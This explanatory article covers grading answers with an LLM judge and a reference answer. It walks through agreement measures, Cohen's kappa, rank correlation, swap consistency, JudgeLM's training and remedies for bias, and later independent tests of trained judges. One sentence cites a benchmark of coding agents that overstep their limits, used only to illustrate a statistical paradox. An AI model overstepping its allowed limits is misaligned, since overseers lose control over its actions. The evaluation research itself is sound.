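# Grading open answers with a language model and a reference answer: reliability, bunched scores and token-limit failures

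## What the judge is given and how its verdicts are checked

LLM-as-a-judge means using a large language model to grade text written by another model or a person. The grading model is called the judge, and the text it grades is the candidate answer. The judge often also receives a reference answer, which the examiner accepts as correct, to use as the standard. The method is useful when a correct answer can be worded in many ways, so a program cannot just check for an exact match, and when human graders would be too slow or expensive.

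*JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) gives an example in which older automatic metrics rank two answers in the wrong order. The question is how many albums the Rosslyn Mountain Boys, a band that released two of its own, would have produced if it had made two more. The reference answer is a 23-word sentence ending in "they would have produced four albums". One candidate answer is "4", and the other is "Rosslyn Mountain Boys produced", which breaks off before giving an answer.

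ROUGE-1, a standard metric, counts the single words two texts share. In its usual form, the score is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. The answer "4" shares no word with the reference, which spells the number out, so it scores 0.00. All four words of the fragment occur in the reference, so it scores 2 × 4 / (4 + 23), or 0.30. Zhu and colleagues scored both answers with seven metrics, and all seven gave the fragment the higher score, including three that use small neural models instead of word counts. JudgeLM, a language model they had trained for grading, gave "4" ten points out of ten and the fragment one.

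Automatic marking by string matching often disagrees with human marking. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) had people mark 1,288 short answers from eight models as correct or incorrect, then compared those marks with three automatic methods. Exact match with the reference correlated with the human marks at 0.22, word overlap at 0.40 and the best language-model judge at 0.85. Under exact match, for example, an answer of "93.5%" is marked wrong if the reference is "93.5".

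Word overlap does much better when answers are names, dates and titles, which people rarely paraphrase. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) compared two automatic graders with human marks on 3,313 list items. The judge matched the human marks on 92.8% of items, and a rule that accepted any item with a ROUGE-1 score of at least 0.5 matched on 89.3%. A judge improves agreement by a few percentage points on answers of this kind, so the reason to use one is mainly to grade longer and freer text.

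*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) named the practice of using a language model as a judge and was the first systematic study of it. The researchers and others had already tried it informally. MT-Bench is a set of 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. The researchers used human preferences from both to test judges, chiefly OpenAI's GPT-4.

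### The forms of grading

In pairwise grading, the judge receives two candidate answers and picks the better one or scores both. In single-answer grading, it receives one answer and scores it. Either form can include a reference answer. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds a list form, in which the judge receives three or more answers and ranks them or picks the best.

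Comparing every pair among 10 models takes 45 comparisons per question, and among 20 models it takes 190. Single-answer grading needs only one call per answer. But Zheng and colleagues point out that a single score may miss small differences between two answers, and that absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise preferences when the judge model changes.

A reference answer helps most where the judge might get the question wrong. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten mathematics questions with pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders, and counted how often it accepted an incorrect answer. It did so in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt, and in 6 when told to solve the problem first. When GPT-4 solved the problem in a separate call and was then given that solution as the reference, the count fell to 3. GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems when it didn't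 see the wrong answers, but was misled when they were in the prompt.

The verdict can be a word or a number. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) told its judges to reply only "correct" or "incorrect". *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) used scores of 0 for no match with the reference, 2 for a partial match and 4 for an exact one. It had each answer scored twice, swapping the order of the reference and the candidate answer, and averaged the results. JudgeLM gives each of two answers a score from 1 to 10, and the answer with the higher score wins. A finer scale allows finer distinctions, but a judge may still give most answers the same score.

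### Tokens and the context window

Models read and write text in tokens, units that are often a word or part of one. The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can handle at once, input and output together. A grading call therefore has to satisfy a simple budget:

instructions + question + reference answer + candidate answers + the judge's own output ≤ context window

The JudgeLM prompt contains a line of instruction, the question, the reference answer, the two candidate answers, and a paragraph on what to rate and how to format the scores, in that order. The model then writes two scores and an explanation. Zhu and colleagues trained it with a maximum length of 2,048 tokens, roughly 1,500 English words, for the prompt and output together. If the instructions take 200 tokens, the question 50, the reference 300 and the output 300, about 600 tokens remain for each candidate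 answer. Without the reference, there would be room for about 750 each.

Many measures that improve grading also take up space in the context window. Worked examples of good grading lengthen the prompt, and in the MT-Bench experiments they made each call four times as expensive. A judge that reasons before it scores needs space for the reasoning, and if that runs out, the score never appears. Conversations take still more space, because grading the second turn of an MT-Bench exchange requires two questions and four replies. When Zheng and colleagues split the turns into separate prompts, the judge had trouble locating the earlier reply. Putting both complete conversations into a single prompt greatly reduced these errors.

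When the material exceeds the token budget, either the software cuts the text to fit (truncation) or the call fails. Any grading call that returns no usable verdict counts as a judge failure, whether the cause is length or a reply in the wrong format.

### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest check on a judge is agreement, the share of its verdicts that match those of a human, a stronger model or an objective test. The choice of comparison matters because a judge that agrees with GPT-4 will share GPT-4's mistakes.

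The best-known agreement figure comes from MT-Bench, for which Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers from six models. On first-turn questions, GPT-4 agreed with a human 85% of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. Both figures exclude ties, including cases where GPT-4's verdict changed when the answers were swapped. This removed 484 of the 1,343 votes behind the GPT-4 figure. With ties included, the figures drop to 66% and 63%, though agreement expected by chance also falls, from 50% with two possible verdicts to 33% with three. With or without ties, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other, but the often-quoted 85% comes from the easier comparison that excludes them. Agreement was about 70% when the compared models' win rates were close and nearly 100% when they were far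 apart.

Those results are for a 2023 model on general chat questions and do not carry over to every task. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 healthcare studies. In those that checked their judge against experts, the judge often showed moderate to strong alignment with them, but reliability varied substantially from task to task.

Agreement can be high for a bad reason. Take 100 answers, of which a human marks 94 as correct:

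| | Judge: correct | Judge: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: correct | 89 | 5 | 94 |
| Human: incorrect | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

The judge agrees with the human on 90 of the 100 answers, 89 that the human marked correct and one that the human marked wrong. It missed the other five wrong answers. A program that marked every answer correct would agree with the human more often, on 94% of the answers.

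Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, P<sub>o</sub>, with the agreement expected by chance, P<sub>e</sub>:

κ = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>)

P<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if both graders kept their overall shares of "correct" and "incorrect" but assigned the labels at random. Here both would say "correct" with probability 0.94 × 0.94 and both "incorrect" with probability 0.06 × 0.06, which sums to 0.887. Kappa is then (0.900 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.11, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The program that marks every answer "correct" gets exactly 0. If half the answers had been wrong and the disagreements had been split equally between the two directions, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80, close to the 0.801 that Han and colleagues measured between trained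 human annotators.

Real data can be as lopsided as the table. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, one judge reached a kappa of 0.85 on a file-reading criterion but −0.01 on another where violations were rare, even though raw agreement there was high. Statisticians call this the prevalence paradox. A handful of disputed cases decides kappa on such data, so a low value means that the test contains too few wrong answers to show whether the judge is poor. Adding more wrong answers fixes this.

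Neither measure shows whether a judge's errors are mostly harsh or mostly lenient. If a judge disagrees with humans on 15 answers in 100, and all 15 are wrong answers that it passed, the model under test scores 15 points too high. If the errors split evenly, they cancel and the score is almost exactly right. Thakur and colleagues graded nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions with 13 judges and found cases of high agreement in which the scores were still 10 to 20 points from the human ones. They replaced kappa with Scott's pi, a similar measure that computes chance agreement from both graders' pooled labels. Where pi was above 0.80, scores stayed within 5 points of the human ones.

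### Rank correlation

When verdicts are numbers, exact matches are too strict a test, and researchers often ask whether the judge puts things in the right order. Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, replaces each score by its rank and computes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of ranks. If no scores tie, this reduces to

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. A value of 1 means identical order and −1 means reversed order. If a human gives four answers 9, 7, 5 and 2 and the judge gives them 6, 5, 4 and 1, ρ is 1, although every one of the judge's scores is too low.

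That tolerance is useful for choosing among models but misleading for almost anything else. In the trivia experiment, a crude test that only checked whether the reference appeared somewhere in the answer ranked the nine models almost as people did, with a ρ of 0.99. Its pi was only 0.64, too low for grading individual answers, but the ranking held up because the errors fell on all the models in much the same way. A high ρ over nine models therefore doesn't imply a high ρ over thousands of single answers.

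Han and colleagues make a similar point about Pearson correlation, which also ignores a constant offset. They tested 54 models as judges, and 36 correlated with human scores at 0.80 or better. Only 27 of those also matched the level of kappa among the human annotators.

Both correlations can be computed only if the scores vary. Ho and colleagues could not compute a correlation for exact match on one model's answers, because every answer scored zero.

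### Swap consistency

Pairwise grading can be checked without human labels by running the judge twice, with the two answers in opposite orders. Swap consistency is the share of pairs on which the verdict stays the same. To measure it, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 opening questions twice and gave the two answers to three judges. GPT-4 was consistent on 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Anthropic's Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Claude-v1 favoured whichever answer came first on 75.0% of pairs. The test was hard because two answers from the same model can be nearly indistinguishable, and a judge with no real preference has little basis for choosing except position.

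The usual remedy for position effects is to have the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders, count a win only if the same answer wins both times, and record a tie otherwise. This doubles the number of calls and removes the effect of position from the results, but it doesn't make the judge any better at telling the answers apart.

A judge can be perfectly consistent but inaccurate, for example if it always picks the longer answer. Zheng and colleagues tested for a preference for longer answers by taking 23 answers that contained a numbered list and adding a reworded copy of the list to each. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each rated the padded version higher in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%.

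## JudgeLM in 2023: a small model trained to grade like GPT-4

GPT-4 was the most consistent judge in the MT-Bench experiments, but using it meant paying OpenAI for every call, sending it every answer, and accepting that the company could change the model between evaluations. Zhu and colleagues built JudgeLM to get similar verdicts from open models that researchers could run on their own machines. They had GPT-4 grade about 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller models to reproduce the grades. They estimated that grading their 5,000 test pairs, without explanations, cost about $60 with GPT-4 and $0.50 with the smallest JudgeLM. They released the first version of their paper in October 2023 and published the final version at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025.

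*PandaLM* (2023) had introduced a trained judge, also called PandaLM, a few months before *JudgeLM*. It had 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from verdicts by GPT-3.5.

### The data and the training

The questions came from four public collections of instructions and conversations, which already contained an answer to each question that could serve as the reference. Scripts removed samples whose reference was obviously incorrect, irrelevant or harmful, and the researchers drew 105,000 of the remaining questions at random. They collected answers from 11 open models, added the reference answer to each question's pool, and picked two answers from each pool at random.

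GPT-4 graded each pair of answers twice, once with the reference answer in the prompt and once without. The researchers instructed it to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and to give each answer one overall score from 1 to 10. Equal scores count as a tie. For most pairs, GPT-4 gave different scores when the prompt included the reference, so the two sets of grades are different answer keys. The researchers used 100,000 questions for training, which cost about $4,000 to grade, and kept 5,000 for testing. The test questions fall into 19 categories, including law, coding and recommendations.

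JudgeLM's main scores are best read as agreement with GPT-4, because both the 2023 version and the final version of the paper name GPT-4's verdicts as the ground truth. In the final version, Zhu and colleagues report that they checked the test set themselves, judging each pair without seeing GPT-4's verdict and then comparing the two. The 2023 version doesn't mention this check, but its main scores are identical.

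The JudgeLM models are fine-tuned versions of Vicuna-7B, 13B and 33B, where B stands for billions of parameters. Vicuna is an open chat model, made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. Each JudgeLM training example was a grading prompt followed by GPT-4's scores and explanation. Fine-tuning adjusts the parameters to make the model more likely to produce GPT-4's response, token by token, after that prompt. The models went through the data three times, and the 2,048-token limit applied to each example.

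JudgeLM agreed with GPT-4 more often when it had more training data, more parameters or a better base model. Without references or any of the remedies described below, the 7B judge agreed with GPT-4 on 75.87% of test pairs after training on 3,500 samples and on 83.71% after 100,000. Size mattered at least as much as data, since the 33B model reached 85.38% with only 3,500 samples. In the version with all the remedies, replacing Vicuna-7B with Llama 2's 7B chat model raised agreement from 81.11% to 83.87%.

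The source of the training data also mattered. LLaMA-7B agreed with GPT-4 on 68.61% of the test pairs when trained on PandaLM's 300,000 samples, and on 71.30% when trained on 3,500 JudgeLM samples. The comparison favours JudgeLM's data because JudgeLM's training samples and the test pairs came from the same collections, and GPT-4 graded both.

Training also made the model reliably produce scores. Without it, Vicuna-13B failed to give a pair of scores on 77% of the test questions, while JudgeLM never failed. Zheng and colleagues had the same problem with Vicuna-13B on MT-Bench, where its output was unusable in 22.5% of cases when they asked it to name the better answer and in 78.8% when they asked for two scores. It would write a sentence such as "Answer A is better than answer B", which a person can understand but a program that requires a fixed format cannot use.

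Zheng and colleagues had instead trained Vicuna-13B on 20,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena as a classifier, which can only choose among fixed labels, in this case A, B and tie. It cannot return a verdict in the wrong format, but it gives no scores or explanations. It matched human votes 56.8% of the time with ties included and 85.5% without them. JudgeLM writes free text, so it can give both scores and reasons, but it learned its output format in training and follows it reliably only to the extent that new prompts resemble the training prompts.

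### Why the score comes before the explanation

JudgeLM writes its scores first mainly for speed. A language model writes one token at a time, so software can stop it once it has written the scores. On one GPU, the 7B judge took 6 hours and 40 minutes to grade the 5,000 pairs when it wrote explanations and 24 minutes when it didn't. On eight GPUs, it took 50 minutes with explanations and 3 minutes without.

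A judge that gives its score first cannot base it on the explanation that follows, because each token depends only on the ones before it. Reasoning first had helped GPT-4 in the MT-Bench mathematics test, but for JudgeLM the order made little difference. A 7B judge trained to explain first agreed with GPT-4 on 75.54% of pairs, against 75.87% for the score-first version, and its swap consistency was 74.39% against 73.45%. The verdicts it changed when the answers were swapped were split more evenly between the two positions, but it changed them almost as often as the score-first version did.

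Users cannot easily reverse this order after training. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) found in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* that JudgeLM kept to its trained format even when told to explain first.

When a model writes its explanation after the score, the explanation can only justify that score. In one example from the JudgeLM paper, the task is to sort a list of flowers into categories. One answer labels the lilac a shrub, the marigold an annual and so on, while the other just repeats the list. An early version of JudgeLM gave an 8 to whichever answer came first and a 6 to the other. When the categorised answer came first, the explanation praised its detail. When the repeated list came first, the explanation called it "concise and accurate" and objected that the other answer's categories were not common in horticulture. A reader who saw only one of these sets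 of scores and explanations would have no reason to suspect that the order of the answers had decided the scores.

### Three biases and three remedies

Zhu and colleagues describe three biases in their judges. Position bias is the tendency to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Knowledge bias appears when the judge lacks the facts needed to grade a question or has learned wrong ones. Format bias, a term they introduced, means that a judge performs worse when it was trained without reference answers but receives one, or was trained with them but receives none.

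They tested a remedy for each on the 7B model with 3,500 training samples. In the table, "favours first" is the share of pairs in which an answer did better when shown first than when shown second, for instance by winning when shown first and only tying when shown second. "Favours second" is the reverse. These two shares and swap consistency add up to 100%.

| Training | Reference in the test | Agreement with GPT-4 (%) | Swap consistency (%) | Favours first (%) | Favours second (%) |
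|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without references | No | 75.87 | 73.45 | 19.83 | 6.72 |
| Without references, plus swap augmentation | No | 76.51 | 78.89 | 15.34 | 5.77 |
| With references | Yes | 80.15 | 81.23 | 11.55 | 7.22 |
| Without references | Yes | 73.09 | 67.75 | 29.44 | 2.81 |
| With references | No | 75.69 | 73.40 | 20.89 | 5.71 |
| Reference drop | No | 76.86 | 77.13 | 17.30 | 5.57 |
| Reference drop | Yes | 80.35 | 81.24 | 11.48 | 7.28 |

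JudgeLM counters position bias with **swap augmentation**, which exchanges the two answers in a training sample along with their GPT-4 scores, so that each answer keeps its score in its new position. Training then rewards the judge less for learning that first answers tend to score higher. The training command that Zhu and colleagues published sets the swap ratio to 0.5, so about half the samples are swapped. Swap augmentation adds no calls at grading time, unlike the usual practice of judging every pair in both orders.

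Swap consistency rose by 5.44 points, but agreement rose by only 0.64 points, or about 32 of the 5,000 pairs. The judge still favoured first answers more than twice as often as second ones. On the flower question, a judge trained this way scored the real categorisation 8 and the repeated list 2, whichever came first.

The method works less well for the explanations than for the scores, because the names "Assistant 1" and "Assistant 2" in the text also have to be swapped. In a swapped training sample printed in the paper, one of these names was left unchanged, so the explanation criticizes the wrong assistant halfway through. The trained judge's explanation for the second flower verdict similarly mixes up the two assistants, but this could not affect the scores, which the judge had already written.

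Reference support addresses knowledge bias. The training prompt includes a reference answer, and JudgeLM is trained to reproduce the verdict GPT-4 gave when shown the same reference. One test question was which of seven companies make semiconductors and which sell cloud software. Without a reference, JudgeLM gave 8 to an answer that wrongly called Intel and AMD cloud-software companies, and 2 to a mostly correct answer. Its explanation stated first that Intel and AMD do not sell cloud software, then that they do. With a reference, JudgeLM gave the mostly correct answer 8 and the wrong one 3.

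A user can also change the verdict by changing the reference. The paper's example is a riddle in which someone shoots one of five birds on a tree. When the reference answer was that four birds remained, JudgeLM gave the answer "four" 10 points and "none" 1. When the reference answer was that the other birds had flown away, JudgeLM gave "four" 3 points and "none" 10, although it still calculated in its explanation that four birds should be left.

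In the table, agreement is 4.28 points higher for the judge trained and tested with references than for the one that never saw any. Part of that difference may come from the GPT-4 verdicts used for scoring. The project's instructions, *JudgeLM for different benchmarks*, use GPT-4's reference-guided verdicts for tests with references and its other verdicts for tests without them, and the reference-guided verdicts may be easier to predict. Swap consistency, which is measured without GPT-4's verdicts, rose by 7.78 points, so the reference did make the judge more consistent.

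**Reference drop** deals with format bias. During training, it randomly replaces some samples that have a reference with the same samples without one, using the verdict GPT-4 gave without the reference. The published command also sets this ratio to 0.5.

The problem that reference drop solves mostly affects judges trained without references and then tested with them. Agreement for such a judge fell to 73.09% and swap consistency to 67.75%, and it favoured the first answer in 29.44% of pairs. A judge trained with references and tested without them reached 75.69% agreement, almost the same as the 75.87% of a judge trained for that format. With reference drop, a single judge reached 80.35% with references and 76.86% without, slightly better than the two specialised judges.

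The mismatch changed the scores for two answers to a question about the *Mona Lisa*. One answer describes the painting at length, repeats itself and drifts into advice about pets, while the other says only that Leonardo da Vinci painted it. A judge trained without references gave the long answer 4 and the short one 7, but when it received a reference, it scored them 8 and 2. After training with reference drop, the judge scored them 4 and 6 both with and without a reference.

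In 2023, Zhu and colleagues attributed format bias to overfitting, meaning that the judge had adapted too closely to one prompt template. In the final version of the paper, they explain more specifically that a judge trained with references learns to rely on the text it receives, while one trained without them learns to rely on what it already knows. As evidence, they note that other changes to the template did little harm. When the 33B judge graded three answers in one prompt, its ranking matched the pairwise ranking in 93.48% of cases.

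### Grading a single answer

JudgeLM learned only from pairs, so grading one answer requires a workaround. The template works as follows:

1. The question goes in as usual.
2. The reference answer goes in the place of the first assistant's answer.
3. The candidate answer goes in the place of the second assistant's answer.
4. The usual instruction follows, asking for two scores from 1 to 10.
5. The software writes "10" at the start of the judge's response, and the judge continues from there with the second score.

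The prompt presents the reference first, as an ordinary competing answer that has already received full marks, and never describes it as a reference. The judge scores the candidate answer by how far it falls short of that first answer. In the Hugging Face discussion of Zhu and colleagues' paper, a user asked how to grade a single answer without a reference, and the lead researcher replied that this mode always needs one.

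Scores from this mode are therefore relative, and an answer better than the reference can at most match its score. Length and detail also count because they are among the criteria in the instruction. In the paper's example, the task is to name the target audience of a line inviting people to take a break from work and have some ice cream. The candidate answer, "adults who are currently in the workforce", got 7 because it was less detailed than the reference. The same answer got 7 in a pairwise test against a plainly wrong answer, but only 5 in a test with three answers, one of them more detailed.

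The candidate answer always comes second, the position these judges favour less. With no remedies and 100,000 training samples, the 7B judge favoured the first answer in 12.31% of pairs and the second in 5.07%. With all three remedies and no reference, the 33B judge favoured the first in 5.55% and the second in 3.09%. In these tests the judge chose both scores, so the results don't show how many points a candidate answer loses when the first score is fixed at 10. Swapping the two answers wouldn't show this either, because the judge would then score the candidate answer before reaching the 10 that is meant to anchor the scale.

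The paper has no accuracy figures for this mode as such. The closest test uses MM-Vet, a benchmark of questions about images, with a modified template. An answer from the reference set again stands first with a score of 10, but the reference also appears under its own heading, and the instruction asks whether the prediction matches it in meaning. JudgeLM never sees the image. The researchers had people mark the answers of LLaVA, an open model that reads images, as completely correct, partly correct or completely wrong, and compared the judges with those marks:

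| Judge | Agreement with human marks (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, with seven worked examples | 95.58 |
| JudgeLM-33B, no examples | 91.74 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 86.70 |
| GPT-3.5, with seven worked examples | 83.03 |

This is a good result for JudgeLM on answers marked by people rather than GPT-4. But the references in the paper's examples are only a word or a short phrase, such as "conditioner", and there are only three possible marks. A judge could do well on this test and still be unable to tell a 6 from an 8 on a long answer. An outside test by Huang and colleagues gives reason for doubt. With a prompt adapted for single answers, JudgeLM-7B's scores correlated with GPT-4's at only 0.398 and 0.384 on two test sets.

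### Over 90% agreement

The paper's abstract reports agreement above 90% with GPT-4 and adds that this exceeds the agreement between humans. The figure belongs to the plain 33B model, which had none of the three remedies and no references, and which reached 90.06%. The version with all three remedies stays just below 90%:

| Judge | Measure (%) | Plain, no reference | All remedies, no reference | All remedies, with reference |
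|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Agreement | 83.71 | 81.11 | 84.08 |
| | Swap consistency | 82.62 | 83.57 | 84.46 |
| 13B | Agreement | 85.87 | 84.33 | 85.47 |
| | Swap consistency | 83.01 | 85.01 | 87.23 |
| 33B | Agreement | 90.06 | 89.03 | 89.32 |
| | Swap consistency | 87.93 | 91.36 | 92.37 |

In the experiments with 3,500 samples, each remedy raised agreement. With 100,000 samples, the remedies together lowered agreement in grading without references by 1.03 to 2.60 points at every model size, while swap consistency went up.

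Reference drop may cause part of the loss, because the judge has to learn two formats from the same number of samples. GPT-4's own position bias may also contribute. On this test set, GPT-4 kept its verdict after a swap on only 85.82% of pairs, so some of its labels depend on the order of the answers. A judge that learns to ignore order can no longer predict those labels. If this is the reason, the judge with lower agreement may be the better one, and agreement with GPT-4 is a poor way to choose between them.

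JudgeLM's 90% agreement partly reflects how well it imitates one version of GPT-4. Huang and colleagues found that a later version of GPT-4 matched only 84.24% of the labels on JudgeLM's test set, fewer than the 33B JudgeLM did.

The 82% human agreement cited in the abstract comes from MT-Bench. It is the agreement between two people on second-turn answers, counting only votes in which both picked a winner. With ties included, it drops to 67%. JudgeLM's 90% includes ties, so in this respect the comparison puts JudgeLM at a disadvantage. The larger problem is that the two figures come from different questions and answers. Agreement depends heavily on how far apart the answers are in quality, as the MT-Bench results had shown. JudgeLM's test pairs were drawn at random from the answers of 11 models and the references, so many of them may have been easy to judge. JudgeLM's figure also measures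 a student model's agreement with its teacher, while the MT-Bench figure measures agreement between two people who had no common training in grading.

Zhu and colleagues added a fairer comparison in the final version, using their own test set and one person's verdicts as the answer key. JudgeLM-33B matched that person on 90.72% of pairs, GPT-4 on 84.48% and a second person on 79.82%. This supports the claim better than the MT-Bench figure does, although it rests on two people's verdicts. Surprisingly, JudgeLM-33B matched the first person more often than GPT-4 did, despite being trained on GPT-4's verdicts. This may be because GPT-4's errors are partly random and training on 100,000 of its verdicts averages some of them out.

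The PandaLM test set gives a more independent check. It has 999 pairs of answers from five small models, and three people voted on the verdict for each pair. About half the questions belong to categories that JudgeLM's own test set lacks, such as business and summarising. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as ties.

| Judge | Agreement with human verdicts (%) |
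|---|---|
| JudgeLM-33B | 75.18 |
| JudgeLM-13B | 68.97 |
| GPT-4 | 66.47 |
| JudgeLM-7B | 65.07 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.96 |
| PandaLM-7B | 59.26 |

JudgeLM-33B beat GPT-4 here by almost 9 points, although Zhu and colleagues took GPT-4's score from the PandaLM paper instead of rerunning the model. JudgeLM-33B's 75.18% agreement with the human verdicts is still about 14 points below its agreement with GPT-4 on its own test set. The PandaLM team had removed samples on which annotators strongly disagreed, keeping agreement among them above 0.85, so the human verdicts were not unusually noisy. A figure of 75% is a better guide than 90% to how often JudgeLM will match people on new material.

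RewardBench is a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. JudgeLM-7B, the smallest model, scored 92.2 on the ordinary chat pairs but 56.1 on a harder set of chat pairs, where guessing would give about 50.

Zhu and colleagues also checked whether a judge trained to grade like GPT-4 would be biased towards GPT-4's answers. JudgeLM rated GPT-4's answer better than GPT-3.5's in 59.0% of comparisons and worse in 16.2%, with ties in the other 24.8%. The researchers then examined 500 of GPT-4's wins and found its answer more accurate, detailed and relevant in 482 of them, so bias is unlikely to explain most of the wins.

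They explain the ties by saying that answers of similar quality tend to get similar scores, but they give no count of ties comparable to the 482 out of 500. A tie in JudgeLM means only that the two scores are equal. The answers may be equally good, or the judge may give the same high score to most competent answers, and we can't tell which from the 24.8% figure.

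## Independent tests of trained judges in 2024

Three research groups tested JudgeLM in 2024 on tasks its developers had not chosen. Most of the labels came from people or from programs that check answers, so JudgeLM could no longer score well just by imitating GPT-4. It did much worse on these tasks than on its own test set.

### Pairs with one correct answer

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on 350 pairs of answers, each with one objectively correct answer and one incorrect answer. The researchers took hard questions with known answers, had OpenAI's GPT-4o attempt each one several times, and kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Programs checked the answers, but a program can reject a correct answer over its formatting, so the researchers also had GPT-4o-mini check each answer and dropped any on which the two disagreed. The final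 set has 154 pairs on college-level knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

The same model wrote both answers in a pair, so they are similar in style, and their average lengths are almost identical (562 and 561 tokens). A judge has to find the mistake without a reference answer.

Each judge compares every pair of answers in both orders. It earns a point if it picks the correct answer twice, or picks it once and calls a tie the other time. Any other result counts as an error, including contradictory verdicts and two ties.

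Tan and colleagues compare the scores with a random-guessing baseline of 50%, which is right for a judge that sees each pair once. Under their two-order rule, a judge that flips a coin each time has to guess right twice, which happens on 25% of pairs (1/2 × 1/2). An uninformed judge's score also depends on how it chooses. A judge that always picks the first answer scores 0%, while one that always picks the answer with more commas scores about 50%, because swapping the answers doesn't change its choice.

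The table shows the trained judges' scores and a breakdown of their 700 verdicts. Auto-J, Prometheus 2 and the Skywork judges are other open models trained for grading.

| Judge | Score (%) | Inconsistent pairs (%) | First better | Second better | Tie | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM-7B | 13.14 | 29.14 | 45 | 114 | 479 | 62 |
| JudgeLM-7B | 25.14 | 59.71 | 399 | 229 | 72 | 0 |
| JudgeLM-13B | 26.86 | 54.57 | 355 | 312 | 33 | 0 |
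| JudgeLM-33B | 35.71 | 38.00 | 344 | 264 | 92 | 0 |
| Prometheus2-7b | 34.86 | 52.29 | 395 | 232 | 0 | 73 |
| Prometheus2-8x7b | 40.29 | 40.00 | 331 | 328 | 0 | 41 |
| Prometheus2-bgb-8x7b | 39.43 | 43.71 | 239 | 215 | 0 | 246 |
| Auto-J | 36.57 | 43.71 | 289 | 378 | 33 | 0 |
| Skywork-8B | 53.43 | 18.86 | 346 | 354 | 0 | 0 |
| Skywork-70B | 57.43 | 18.29 | 390 | 310 | 0 | 0 |

Ties change the chance level a little. Suppose a judge ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability a, the second with probability b and a tie with probability t. Its expected score is

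ab + t(a + b)

The correct answer comes first in one run and second in the other, so ab is the chance of picking it both times. The other term is the chance of picking it once and calling a tie once. With the shares in the table, JudgeLM-7B would score 28% by guessing, the 13B model 27% and the 33B model 30%. Sampling error on 350 pairs is about 5 points either way, so the two smaller models did no better than guessing, and the 33B model probably did slightly better.

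When the two answers in a pair were swapped, JudgeLM-7B kept its verdict on more than 82% of pairs in its own test set but on only 40% in Tan and colleagues' test, where random choice would give 50%. This was partly because Tan and colleagues had to cut many answers to fit JudgeLM's 2,048-token limit.

PandaLM scored lowest mainly because 479 of its 700 verdicts were ties. The bgb version of Prometheus 2 gave no usable verdict in 246 cases, with replies such as "10/10" and "Neither A nor B". JudgeLM always gave a valid pair of scores, as it had on its own test set, but the scores were a poor indicator of which answer was correct.

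General models did better, especially those that reason at length before replying. Tan and colleagues prompted them to write their own answer before comparing the candidates. GPT-4o scored 56.57% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.29%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 70.57%, 76.57% and 80.86% at its low, medium and high effort settings, and at high effort it judged all 42 coding pairs correctly.

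A judge's score was usually close to the share of questions it could solve itself. GPT-4o solved 54.57% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64.57%. The two figures differed more within subjects. GPT-4o solved 73.81% of the coding problems but judged only 59.52% of the coding pairs correctly, while in mathematics it was better at judging than solving. Without a reference, a judge has to work out much of the answer itself, which helps explain why reasoning models do so well.

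GPT-4o is at a disadvantage on this benchmark because it includes only questions that GPT-4o answers inconsistently. When the researchers built 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers instead, Claude's score fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, below GPT-4o's 53.9%.

### Trivia answers marked against a reference

JudgeBench tests judges without references, whereas Thakur and colleagues gave their judges a list of accepted answers to each trivia question. Eleven of their 13 judges were language models, including JudgeLM-7B, and the other two were string checks. The judges graded answers from nine models, including base and chat versions of Llama 2. Three people also marked a sample of 1,200 answers and on average each matched the majority verdict 98.5% of the time, so ambiguous questions explain few of the judges' errors.

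JudgeLM-7B did about as well as the "contains" check, which accepts an answer if any of the references appears in it. JudgeLM's agreement with people, measured by Scott's pi, which corrects for chance, was 0.65, against 0.64 for "contains". GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.87, and the 70B versions of Llama 3 and 3.1 reached 0.88. The prompt required a one-word verdict on a single answer, which is not the format JudgeLM was trained on.

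"Contains" and JudgeLM have nearly equal values of pi, but they usually err in opposite directions. "Contains" scored all nine models 10 to 22 points too low because it rejects correct answers that are worded differently from the listed ones. JudgeLM scored eight of the nine 2.5 to 10.5 points too high and the other 8.5 points too low. In ranking the models, "contains" swapped one pair of neighbours and JudgeLM swapped three, so the rank correlation with the human scores was 0.99 for "contains" and 0.95 for JudgeLM.

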